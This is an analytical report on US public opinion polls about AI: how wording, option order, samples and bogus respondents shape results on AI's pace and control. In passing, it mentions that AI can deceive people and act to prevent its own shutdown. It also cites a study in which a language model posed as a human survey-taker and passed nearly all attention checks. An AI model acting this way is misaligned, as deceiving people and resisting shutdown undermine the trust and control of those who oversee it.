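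Bryson Gillette varied the kind of AI by asking the same people about both superhuman AI and expert-level AI, which it defined as performing as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% said only once it is safe and controllable, or 57% in total. For superhuman AI, the total was 64%, including 30% who said never. More people rejected the more powerful system outright, but most of those who wanted to hold back one also wanted to hold back the other.

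The strength of the proposed action matters at least as much. In the AI Policy Institute's May survey, 83% wanted slower progress, but only 50% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". At least 33% therefore wanted slower progress without endorsing the stronger statement. The gap between the parties also depended on the question. When asked to choose between faster and slower progress, 82% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans chose slower, but 43% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans agreed with the stronger statement.

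"Stopped or significantly slowed" is a poor phrase because it combines two policies. Someone who wants a ten-year halt can agree with it, and so can someone who wants each new model to take twice as long. The Future of Life Institute separated some of these policies and found 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. This pause has no end date, although the word suggests a temporary halt, and it becomes a ban if nobody can prove that the technology is safe. Its supporters could include both people who imagine six months of tests and people who imagine fifty years without advanced AI.

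Agreement bias can raise these figures further, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, out of politeness or to finish sooner. To measure the bias, a pollster can show half the sample the statement "It would be good if AI progress slowed" and the other half "It would be bad if AI progress slowed". Suppose, in an invented example with no unsure respondents, that 60% agree with the first statement and 50% agree with the second. Support for slower progress is then 60% by the first wording and 50% by the second, since the other half disagreed that slowing would be bad. The average, 55%, is the better estimate, and agreement bias is adding about 5 points to whichever view the statement expresses.

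Bryson Gillette's survey shows signs of agreement bias. Respondents rated several approaches separately and could support all of them. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but three other approaches were more popular, including heavily regulated development. Since both had majority support, at least a few people must have supported both. But the bias is not overwhelming, since 66% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's May survey disagreed with the statement that it doesn't matter to them whether AI generated what they read or watch.

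### When the question mentions China

Pollsters who mention China have done so in different parts of the question. Fox News mentioned it in the option for rapid development, which should have made that option more attractive. Only 19% chose it, fewer than the 23% who chose speed in the Axios Harris poll, which didn't mention China. The two polls differ in almost every other respect too, so this doesn't show that the argument about China fails. When America's New Majority Project raised the threat of Chinese dominance, support for the fastest development rose by 14 points. Fox News may have found so little support for speed because it offered "careful" as the alternative and asked for a single "top priority", so voters who valued both care and a lead over China had to rank them.

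The AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans about China in a late June 2024 survey that TIME reported. In one question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option also involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried mainly about China could have chosen it for that reason.

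Another question in that survey asked voters to choose between two ways of using an American lead. Half wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China, and 27% chose neither. Support for the first option can't be read simply as support for slowing down, because the option assumes that America leads and can make other countries obey. It therefore appeals to people who want America to be in charge of powerful AI as well as to people who fear it. In June 2026 the institute again made rivalry part of the cautious option. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters ranked keeping powerful AI from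 adversaries above accelerating innovation.

Daniel Colson, the institute's director, concluded from the 2024 polling that voters want "some third way". He thinks they don't see stopping AI as an option but consider it risky to give the industry free rein, so they prefer development with guardrails. There is good evidence that many people want both safety rules and a lead over other countries. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views. These people have to give up something they want if a poll lets them choose only between rules and a lead.

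The evidence that voters reject stopping AI is weaker. Neither of the June 2024 questions about China offered an end to AI development, so respondents could not choose or reject it. The institute's survey in early May had found 50% in favour of stopping AI or slowing it significantly, and the Future of Life Institute later found a majority for a pause. A compromise also has an advantage in polls whatever it contains, because people who are unsure tend to avoid extremes. Safety tests look moderate when the other options are no rules and a total ban. If a two-year pause replaces the "no rules" option, the pause looks moderate instead. A pollster can test whether voters want guardrails or are only choosing the middle option by giving each list to a random half of the sample and measuring how far support for safety tests falls.

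### The order and number of options

Despite their different wording, AIMS and Verasight both found more people concerned that AI is moving too fast, or in favour of slowing it, than on the opposite side. AIMS found about twenty people who thought AI was advancing too fast for each one who thought it too slow. Verasight, which gave arguments for both sides, found nearly twice as many people for slowing down as for speeding up. Good wording matters most for the claim that a majority favours slowing AI, since Verasight's 47% is below half and the AI Policy Institute's 83% is far above it.

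The order of the options is also unlikely to explain the large leads. People reading a list on a screen tend to favour the options near the top, while people listening on the phone tend to favour the last one they heard. Fox News rotated its two options so that each came first for some voters, which cancels the effect on average. Order would have had to move 30 points to turn an even split into 80–20. The AI Policy Institute's results sheet lists "faster" first and doesn't mention rotation. If every respondent saw the options in that order on a screen, the order probably helped "faster", and rotation would have raised the 83% slightly.

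A reasonable objection to middle options is that some people choose them to avoid thinking, while a forced choice reveals which way they lean. But a forced choice counts a weak lean the same as a wish for government action. Pollsters can measure both by offering a middle answer first, then asking those who take it which side they would choose if they had to, and both figures are worth publishing.

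A longer list of options also gives each answer a smaller share, and everyone who didn't choose an answer can be miscounted as opposing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". The 95% includes people who weren't sure and about 11% who were happy for superhuman AI to be developed through normal business processes, which is roughly how companies are racing to build it now. The same arithmetic would mean that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban, since 30% said "never". The institute's figure of 64% is easier to defend, but it adds the 30% to the 34% who would allow development once somebody had confirmed that it was safe, as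 Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* makes clear.

### A model question

A pollster who wants to measure views on pace, without asking about control, could use this wording:

> Companies are working to make AI systems more capable. Some people want this work to go faster, because AI could bring new medicines and raise people's incomes. Others want it to go slower, because AI could cause serious accidents and take people's jobs. Compared with now, how fast should companies make AI more capable?
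>
> Much faster / Somewhat faster / At about the same speed / Somewhat slower / Much slower / Not sure

The question is about making AI "more capable" so that respondents think about development and not about chatbots at work. It doesn't use terms such as "superintelligence", which would need a long explanation. Pollsters who want opinions on superhuman AI should ask about it separately and publish their description of it with the result.

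Both arguments are the same length and say what AI "could" do. Each mentions one effect on society and one on people's livelihoods. Verasight's arguments were less balanced, because they said AI "will" make lives better but only "could" disrupt livelihoods. The options contain no words like "careful" or "reckless", and respondents aren't asked to agree or disagree with a statement. Before the survey, the pollster should show the wording to people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI, and ask whether it puts their case fairly.

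"Compared with now" gives everyone the same starting point, although people may disagree about how fast AI is moving. The middle option is for people content with the present speed, and "not sure" is for people with no opinion. Pew Research Center (2025) reverses the order of its answer scales for some respondents and keeps "not sure" at the end, which would work well here too. The two arguments should swap places along with the options, so that half the sample reads the case for going slower first.

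The list leaves out stopping altogether because including it would add an extra option on the slower side. The pollster can ask about a stop in the next question and specify how long it would last: "Would you support or oppose a law that stopped companies from making AI more capable for two years?" People who chose "much slower" may still oppose the law. The pollster could also replace "two years" with "six months" or "ten years" for randomly chosen groups.

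Any mention of China belongs in a separate version of the question, given to a random half of the sample. In that version, the case for speed would include the argument that the United States could stay ahead of China, and the case for slowing down would include the argument that a race with China could lead both countries to skip safety tests. The difference between the two halves' answers would show the effect of bringing up China with an argument on each side. With 1,000 people in each half, that difference has a margin of error of about 4 points before any design effect, so a pollster could detect a change as large as the 14 points that America's New Majority Project found, but might miss a small one.

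The question about pace should come before any about fear of AI, trust in technology companies or recent accidents. The pollster should publish the full wording, the order of the questions and the share for every answer. The AI Policy Institute says on its home page that 82% of people prefer slowing AI down, while its August 2023 announcement put the figure at 72%. Without the wording and date of each, a reader can't tell whether the figures answer two different questions or whether one is a mistake.

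## Asking who should control AI

Pollsters do ask whether people worry about AI concentrating power, but they rarely ask what people would give up to prevent it. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 American adults in March 2025 and found that 74% were concerned about AI leading to "the concentration of power in technology companies" (43% very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned). Another 12% weren't concerned, and 13% weren't sure.

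### How worried people are

YouGov asked about fourteen other possible harms in the same list, and most of them worried people about as much. The average share concerned across all fifteen was 76%, and the lowest was 64%, for AI reinforcing society's biases. Concentrated power ranked tenth by the share who were "very concerned", well behind deepfakes (58%) and the loss of privacy (53%). Someone who had never thought about who controls AI could still call it somewhat concerning when it appears in a list of harms.

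When YouGov (2026) repeated the question a year later, the total concerned about concentrated power was again 74%, and that harm again ranked tenth. The share who were very concerned rose from 43% to 46%, but this is within the margin of error for the change, which is about 6 points. YouGov showed each person only ten of the fifteen harms this time, so about 730 people answered this item.

In March 2025, 76% were also concerned that AI would increase "the power of surveillance states", so at least half the sample was concerned about both companies and states. Some may have been thinking of China rather than the US government. Still, the overlap fits Buterin's informal polls, in which voters rejected all three kinds of monopolist.

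In Bryson Gillette's survey, 63% of respondents called concentrated power a good reason not to build expert-level AI, and 65% called it a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute lists it with human extinction among the top reasons. But respondents rated each reason separately, and all six reasons against superhuman AI scored between 61% and 66%. To find out which reason matters most, a pollster would have to ask people to choose one.

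Bryson Gillette also found that 75% of people who knew a lot about AI's current abilities considered concentrated power a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew little. Part of this difference may come from how the firm measured knowledge. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe this have more reason to fear AI in general. The high scorers were more worried about every risk on the list.

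### Who should own AI

Pollsters can't tell what people want done about concentration just from knowing that they worry about it. A poll needs separate questions about who should own AI systems, who should regulate them and whom people trust, because a company can be privately owned, heavily regulated and distrusted by its customers at once. Whether developers should publish their models is another question.

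The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed this in a bill. TechRadar (2026) reports that support fell to 64% when the pollster tied the plan to Sanders, and interprets the small drop as a sign of agreement between the parties. The drop could also have been small because gains among Democrats offset losses among Republicans, and only a breakdown by party would show which happened.

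Respondents may have wanted the income from the shares more than a say in running the companies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a July survey in which 1,000 adults could tick any of seven policy ideas. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend, but only 39.9% ticked it, far below the 69% for a milder policy. People can approve of almost any idea that sounds fair when asked about it alone, but they tend to tick only the few they care about when given a list.

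Public ownership could also concentrate control. A fund with half the stock of every AI company would have a lot of influence over all of them, and whoever appointed its managers would have more power over AI than any chief executive has now. To find out if people want this, a pollster can ask whether the fund should vote on company decisions or only collect dividends.

### Who should regulate it

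In its December 2025 poll, Fox News also asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate "the development and use" of AI in the United States. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while another 11% said nobody should regulate AI. The margin of error on the industry's 2-point lead over the states is about 4.5 points, so the top three are effectively tied. Fox News reported that women and younger voters leaned towards the industry, and men and voters over 65 towards Congress.

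Many people would let the industry regulate itself even though most worry about its power. These views are compatible because the question asked whom they trusted *most*, so someone who distrusted everyone on the list still had to pick the least bad. Earlier in the same interview, 64% of voters had disapproved of the job Democrats in Congress were doing and 62% had said the same of Republicans, which probably made respondents less likely to choose Congress. Others may have thought that only the industry understands the technology well enough.

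Party loyalty doesn't explain much of the result. In the same poll, 44% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, but only 11% trusted the president most to regulate AI. At least about three-quarters of those who approved of him therefore didn't choose him.

In May 2026 Fox News asked about each body separately. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% said so of state governments. "Responsibility" is ambiguous here, since one voter may want the companies to write the rules, while another may want them to pay for the damage they cause.

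Whether people prefer federal or state control also depends on how pollsters word the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. But in YouGov's April survey, 31% supported the federal government blocking state laws on AI, 40% opposed it and 30% weren't sure. These answers are compatible because people can want the federal government to lead and still want their own state to be able to add its own laws.

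Opposition to blocking the states was stronger in a Morning Consult poll of about 1,800 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. In that poll, 57% thought states should be able to pass AI laws and 24% thought they shouldn't. The reason given for allowing state laws was that states could "address local needs and concerns", and the reason given against was that companies would avoid "a patchwork of regulations". Voters who dislike technology companies would be unlikely to choose an option whose only stated benefit goes to those companies. A fairer question would have included a benefit to the public, such as the same protection in every state.

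### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little confidence in either companies or the government to handle AI well. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% doubted the government's ability to regulate it. The surveys were more than a year apart and asked about different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that people trust the government less than companies.

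Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,002 voters whether big tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big tech was chosen by 52% and big government by 47%, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. The 5-point lead in 2026 is too small to be sure of, but the change since 2019 is large enough. Fox News polled only by telephone in 2019 and now lets some voters answer online, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shift. The question doesn't mention AI, though, and voters may have been thinking about social media or their personal data.

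Questions about "tech companies" in general have the same weakness. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of about 1,200 adults in which 71% said these companies have too much power and 2% too little. Demand Progress (2025) asked more narrowly about the companies' influence over AI policy. In a survey about AI itself for Napolitan News Service (2025), 59% of voters thought AI gives more power to the companies that make it than to the people who use it. Those voters were describing what they think AI does, and some of them may not mind it.

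When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulators second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies fourth. For advice on AI safety, they most trusted university researchers and international bodies, although one in five trusted nobody. People who trust a researcher's advice may not want that researcher to have a veto. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though they differ little on AI itself. A scientific body in charge of AI might therefore start with more support from one party than the other.

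Surveys in Britain show a similar lack of trust. Dreksler and colleagues, who reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom, found low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, often limited trust in governments, and general support for international governance of AI. They warn against applying these results elsewhere, since people in China and India, for example, are often more optimistic about AI. YouGov later asked Europeans about regulating AI and large technology companies in September and December 2025, and publishes its full tables.

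### Whether anyone can win a majority

Polls like the one Fox News ran in December have led some to think the public distrusts AI companies but can't agree on who should control AI instead. How true this looks depends on which answers a poll offers.

| Survey | How people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Pick the one they trust most to regulate AI, or say nobody should | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation 11% |
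| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Say who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI | Scientific organisations about half in total, companies in fourth place |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Say whether the federal government or the states should lead | Federal government 52% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Say how much responsibility each body should have | "A great deal": tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |

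Fox News' December poll split government into three options, the states, Congress and the president, but listed the tech industry as one. The three government options got 61% in total. If the question had offered only "the tech industry" and "government", the industry would probably have lost by a wide margin. Even if everyone who wanted no regulation had sided with the industry, giving it 39%, almost a fifth of the people who chose some part of government would have had to switch sides for it to tie.

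Most voters would put some part of government, rather than the companies, in charge of AI, but they disagree about which part. A law has to name a regulator, and people who trust only their state may not support a bill that gives the job to Congress. An advocate can also easily make any one regulator look unpopular by adding more options to the poll question.

International control has less support than Bryson Gillette's ranking might suggest. In Fox News' May survey, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. Bryson Gillette's option was described as both "international" and "scientific", and it may have been popular more because of the word "scientific".

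### Why worry doesn't settle what to do

Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI could favor any of several remedies, such as antitrust law, public ownership, regulation, open release or delay. In the YouGov survey that Axios reports, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies and 3% were opposed. The article also mentions a letter urging the United States not to ban Chinese open-source models. A person could want to break up the largest companies and still disagree with that letter.

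Open release spreads control, but it also makes the model available to criminals. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 70% were concerned about AI creating harmful weapons, so at least 44% of the sample were concerned about both weapons and concentrated power. Open release would ease one of these people's concerns and worsen the other, and their answers don't show which matters more to them.

InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* reports that 81% of respondents in the 1,690-person Verasight survey would let the government block the release of AI systems it considered too risky. If the same people answered both questions, at least half supported both this veto and the transfer of company stock to a public fund. They would shift a lot of power from the companies to the state. "Release" in this question could mean launching a product as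 well as publishing weights, so the 81% doesn't measure opposition to open models, but it suggests that the public doesn't want everything published.

People who worry about concentration may still oppose a delay, because they want rivals to catch up with the leader quickly or fear that a pause would protect whichever company was ahead when it began. People can also trust the companies and still want them to go slowly. In Fox News' December poll, 28% of voters trusted the industry most and 80% favoured careful development, so at least 8% must have given both answers.

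### Questions that would show what people want

To measure support for open release, a pollster has to explain what it is and give the main argument on each side:

> A company that builds a powerful AI model can keep it private or publish it, so that anyone can download it, use it and change it. Some people want these models published, because this would stop a few companies from controlling AI. Others want them kept private, because criminals could misuse a published model and nobody could take it back. What should the law do about the most capable models?
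>
> Require companies to publish them / Let companies decide / Forbid companies to publish them / Not sure

"Let companies decide" shouldn't count as support for openness, because it leaves companies free not to publish their models. To test whether people favour publishing because they fear that a few companies will control AI, the pollster could present that concern to a random half of the sample and give the other half a different argument for publishing, such as that outside researchers could check the models for faults. If support for publishing is higher in the first half, the concern about control is changing people's answers.

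The same method works for delay:

> One company may soon build AI far more capable than anyone else's. Would you support or oppose a law that stopped every company from building such AI for five years, [so that no single company could control it / so that researchers could make it safer], even if the law also delayed new medicines by five years?

Each person sees only one of the two reasons in brackets, so a difference in support larger than chance would explain would show which reason persuades more people. If 60% accepted the delay for safety but only 40% accepted it to prevent one company's control, the 60% wouldn't be evidence that people would wait to avoid a monopoly.

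A question about who should build the most capable AI should offer more options than industry or government, such as several competing companies under government rules, a single project run by the US government, a single project run by many governments, anyone who wants to build it, and nobody. Respondents should first say whether each option would be acceptable and then name their favourite. An international project might be the favourite of only 15% but acceptable to 60%. It would then be a better compromise than a national project that was the favourite of 30% and unacceptable to everyone else.

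A poll outside the United States needs different answer options. A Belgian who rejects "several competing companies" may object to all companies or only to American ones, and a Belgian national project may not seem realistic. The pollster could list European companies and non-European ones as separate options, and replace the national project with one run by the European Union.

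## Choosing a sample and detecting a change after an event

A well-worded question still gives misleading results if the people who reply don't represent the population being studied, and two sound polls can show a misleading trend if different kinds of people replied at each date.

### Where respondents come from

A social media poll has no statistical sample because nobody selects the respondents. The pollster usually gets no data on their age or politics, so weighting can't correct the result. If the poll is repeated after an event such as an AI accident, worried people may share it more widely, and the percentage who want a slowdown will then rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

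A pollster using an opt-in panel at least knows something about the respondents. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults, in which a market research company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers reweighted the answers by those traits and others, including internet use. Weighting by internet use is sensible for a survey about AI, but an online survey still can't reach people who are never online.

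AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, samples from a probability panel called AmeriSpeak. Its July 2026 poll had a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. The poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* drew its sample at random from a list of registered voters, so it left out adults who aren't registered.

In 2023 Pew Research Center compared probability-based and opt-in panels with reliable figures from government surveys and other sources, and found that the opt-in samples had roughly twice the average error. No such benchmark exists for opinions about AI, so a pollster can't check directly which kind of panel measures opinion on the pace of AI more accurately.

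The stated margin of error can help a reader judge a sample, but not all pollsters calculate it the same way. The last column of this table gives the design effect that each stated margin implies. A figure of 1 means that the pollster did not adjust the margin for weighting.

| Poll | Source of respondents | Sample | Stated margin (points) | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Probability panel | 1,165 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
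| The Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Opt-in panel | 1,549 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Web panels | 1,007 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Voter file | 1,001 | 3 | about 1 |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Text messages and a panel | 2,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Fox News and Bryson Gillette weighted their samples, so their results are less precise than the stated margins suggest. With a design effect of 1.7, Bryson Gillette's margin would be 2.9 points. Bryson Gillette describes its respondents as "randomly selected", but random selection from a panel of volunteers doesn't make the volunteers typical.

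### Bogus and automated answers

Opt-in panels usually pay people for completing surveys, which gives some of them a reason to click through without reading. In an experiment Pew Research Center published in 2024, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share is close to zero.

Careless answers distort small percentages most, relative to their size. Suppose 5% of a sample choose at random among three options, and among the rest, 71% think AI is moving too fast and 1% think it is moving too slowly. The poll will then show about 69% and 2.6%. The majority barely changes, but the group who think AI is moving too slowly looks more than twice its real size.

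Pollsters try to limit the effect of duplicate and inattentive responses. Narrative Strategies, which recruited voters through an online exchange for survey respondents, took steps to prevent duplicates and screened out inattentive people. For its *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer for anyone reading them.

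Attention checks no longer stop every automated respondent. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that used a language model to fill in surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and background. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks it was given. This shows that such cheating is possible, but not how many answers in a typical panel come from such programs. They could be a particular problem in polls about AI, because their answers about AI would depend on the model and its user's instructions.

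A change in the share of bogus answers can also look like a change in opinion. If 70% of real respondents say "too fast" at both dates, but random answers grow from 2% to 10% of the sample, the reported figure falls by 3 points. A pollster tracking opinion should therefore publish the share of respondents who failed its checks at each date. Bogus respondents have more trouble getting into probability panels in large numbers, because people can join only if the pollster invites them, though an invited member can still use a chatbot to answer the questions.

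### Answers without an opinion

Real, attentive people also give answers that mean little. Someone who has never thought about the pace of AI may pick an option because the pollster asked, then pick a different one next week. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

A "don't know" option helps identify some of the respondents who have no opinion. The Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026 didn't offer one, and 71% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said too slow. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov asked a similar question with a "don't know" option. This time 65% chose "too quickly", 22% "about the right pace", 1% "too slowly" and 12% "don't know".

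If opinion stayed the same for those three weeks and the rest of the wording made no difference, about half of the people with no opinion would have chosen "too fast" in the first poll, and most of the others would have chosen "right pace". Among people who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said "too quickly". The undecided would then be less worried than everyone else, and forcing them to answer would increase the shares choosing both answers. Sampling error makes the exact split uncertain.

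Leaving out the undecided can also make poll results more similar. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly" and 16% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", almost the same as in the second YouGov poll. Pollsters should also publish the original percentages, because people who aren't sure are part of the public.

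Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 33% of respondents weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation. This included 42% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 28% of heavy users. A poll that forced everyone to choose would count many guesses as opinions, and people with little experience of AI would be more likely to guess.

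Asking the same people twice is another way to look for unsettled opinions. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's answers in February–March and June–July on whether AI will be good or bad for the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Some of the movement must be real change, and some comes from imprecise answers. But even people's reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66, so their opinions were about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour.

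### How many people a pollster needs

The simplest way to measure change is a repeated cross-section, which Pew Research Center (2026) uses for its question on the increased use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier. The margin of error for 2026 was 1.8 points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin on the change is about 2.5 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

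Before the first survey, the pollster should decide how small a change it needs to detect. Suppose it wants to detect a rise from 65% to 70% in the share who say AI is moving too fast. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the rise if it is real. For two independent samples, the number of people needed in each is roughly

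*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.65 and *p*₂ = 0.70, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,400 people per wave.

Weighting raises the required sample size. Annenberg's survey had a design effect of 1.67, which would raise 1,400 to about 2,300, and YouGov's design effect of about 2 would raise it to roughly 2,800. Smaller changes require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 65% to 68% takes about 3,900 people per wave before any design effect, and many AI polls have between 1,000 and 2,000. When such a poll finds "no significant change" after an event, opinion may still have moved by several points.

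Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number of people needed. If *n* is the size of each of two separate samples and *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers, the pollster needs about *n* × (1 − *r*) people. With a correlation of 0.4, interviewing about 820 people twice can detect the same size of change as two separate samples of 1,400.

Annenberg's 2026 survey shows how reinterviewing the same people can make an estimate of change more precise, because 1,241 people took part in both waves. When the waves are treated as separate samples, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). When each person is compared with their own earlier answer, the rise is 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). The second interval is narrower, but both include zero, so neither method establishes a rise. By both methods,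 opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area grew by about 12 points, far more than chance would explain.

In that survey, 93% of respondents in the first wave came back for the second. If a panel loses many more people than that, adding a fresh sample at the second date helps show whether the dropouts or the earlier interview affected the result.

### A seven-point gap that isn't a trend

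The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 71% of respondents chose "too fast" in YouGov's early May poll and 64% did in AP-NORC's late September poll. The difference looks like a fall in concern. YouGov had 1,549 respondents. AP-NORC had 2,140, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*.

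The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the gap between two independent polls it is

√(0.71 × 0.29/1,549 + 0.64 × 0.36/2,140) = 0.0155,

or about 1.5 points. The gap of 7 points is four and a half times as large. Allowing for a design effect of 2 in the YouGov poll and 1.7 in the AP-NORC poll (the figure implied by its July survey) raises the standard error to 2.1 points. The gap is still more than three times that size, so chance is a poor explanation.

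The difference between the YouGov and AP-NORC results could reflect a real change in opinion, but it could also come from differences in how the polls were done. YouGov used an opt-in panel and interviewed adult citizens, while AP-NORC used a probability panel and covered all adults, including noncitizens. The polls also worded their questions differently and asked different questions beforehand.

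The other answers also cast doubt on a simple fall in concern. In both polls, 27% thought the pace was right. The share saying "too slow" was 2% in May and 8% in September. If people had become less concerned over the summer, most would probably have moved from "too fast" to "about right" rather than to "too slow". A difference between the panels or the questions seems more likely, though these two polls can't prove it.

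To find out whether concern fell, YouGov would have to ask its panel the May question again, or AP-NORC would have to ask its panel the September question again. If both pollsters had asked both questions on the same day, the results would also show how much of the gap came from the panels and how much from the wording. YouGov (2026) was more careful with its own May and June polls, calling the questions "similar" without saying that opinion had changed between them.

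### Comparing interviews before and after an event

Sometimes news breaks while a survey is under way. Pew Research Center describes this as a problem for pollsters, whose fieldwork for an international survey can take more than eight weeks in some places. Researchers have also used such timing to estimate an event's effect. They treat people interviewed before the event as a control group and those interviewed afterwards as the exposed group, then subtract one group's average answer from the other's.

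The standard guide is *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, *Political Analysis*, 2019), which gives two main assumptions.

Excludability means that the interview date affects the answer only through the event. It fails if something else happened at the same time, or if opinion was already moving. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which took place on France's national holiday, so a survey might pick up the effect of either. If opinion was already moving, almost any date would seem to mark a change. Politicians and journalists also react to an event, and a survey then measures the combined effect of the event and their reactions.

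Ignorability means that the people interviewed before and after the event would have given the same answers, on average, if they had faced the same circumstances. Let *Y*(0) be the answer a person would give without the event, *Y*(1) the answer with it, and *T* whether the interview came after it. Ignorability requires *T* to be independent of *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), as it would be if the pollster had tossed a coin to decide when to interview each person.

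Few surveys work like that. Muñoz and colleagues examined the European Social Survey of 2014, whose interviewers keep trying people they can't reach at first. In 18 of 21 countries, people who needed more attempts gave their interviews later. Those interviewed early were older, less educated and more often out of work or retired. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that when fieldwork moves from place to place, people interviewed before an event may also live in different places from those interviewed after it.

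Researchers can check whether the people interviewed before the event match those interviewed after it on traits such as age, education and region, then adjust for differences. They shouldn't adjust for anything the event could have changed. After an AI accident, for example, adjusting for how worried people are about AI could remove the effect the researchers want to measure. Comparing only interviews close to the event makes it less likely that something else caused the change, but leaves fewer people to compare.

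A better survey assigns interview dates at random, an arrangement called a rolling cross-section. Annenberg's summer survey had a similar form, with one batch of 652 respondents in late June and another of 668 in mid-July. If the centre had assigned people to the batches at random, the groups interviewed before and after an event between those dates would have been comparable. Even then, the margin of error on the difference between them would have been about 7 percentage points.

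### The poll that straddled OpenAI's pause

AP-NORC's September poll, conducted from Thursday 24 to Monday 28 September, looks suited to this method. OpenAI had announced by Friday the 25th that it would pause training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India were reporting this by Sunday.

Splitting the sample by interview date could show whether people interviewed after the announcement answered differently from those interviewed before it. If each group had 1,070 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, assuming a design effect of 1.7, and AP-NORC would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 7 or 8 points. If only 15% of the interviews came before the announcement, the change would have to be over 10 points for the same chance of detection. We could learn almost nothing from a small difference, though a large one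 would be worth investigating.

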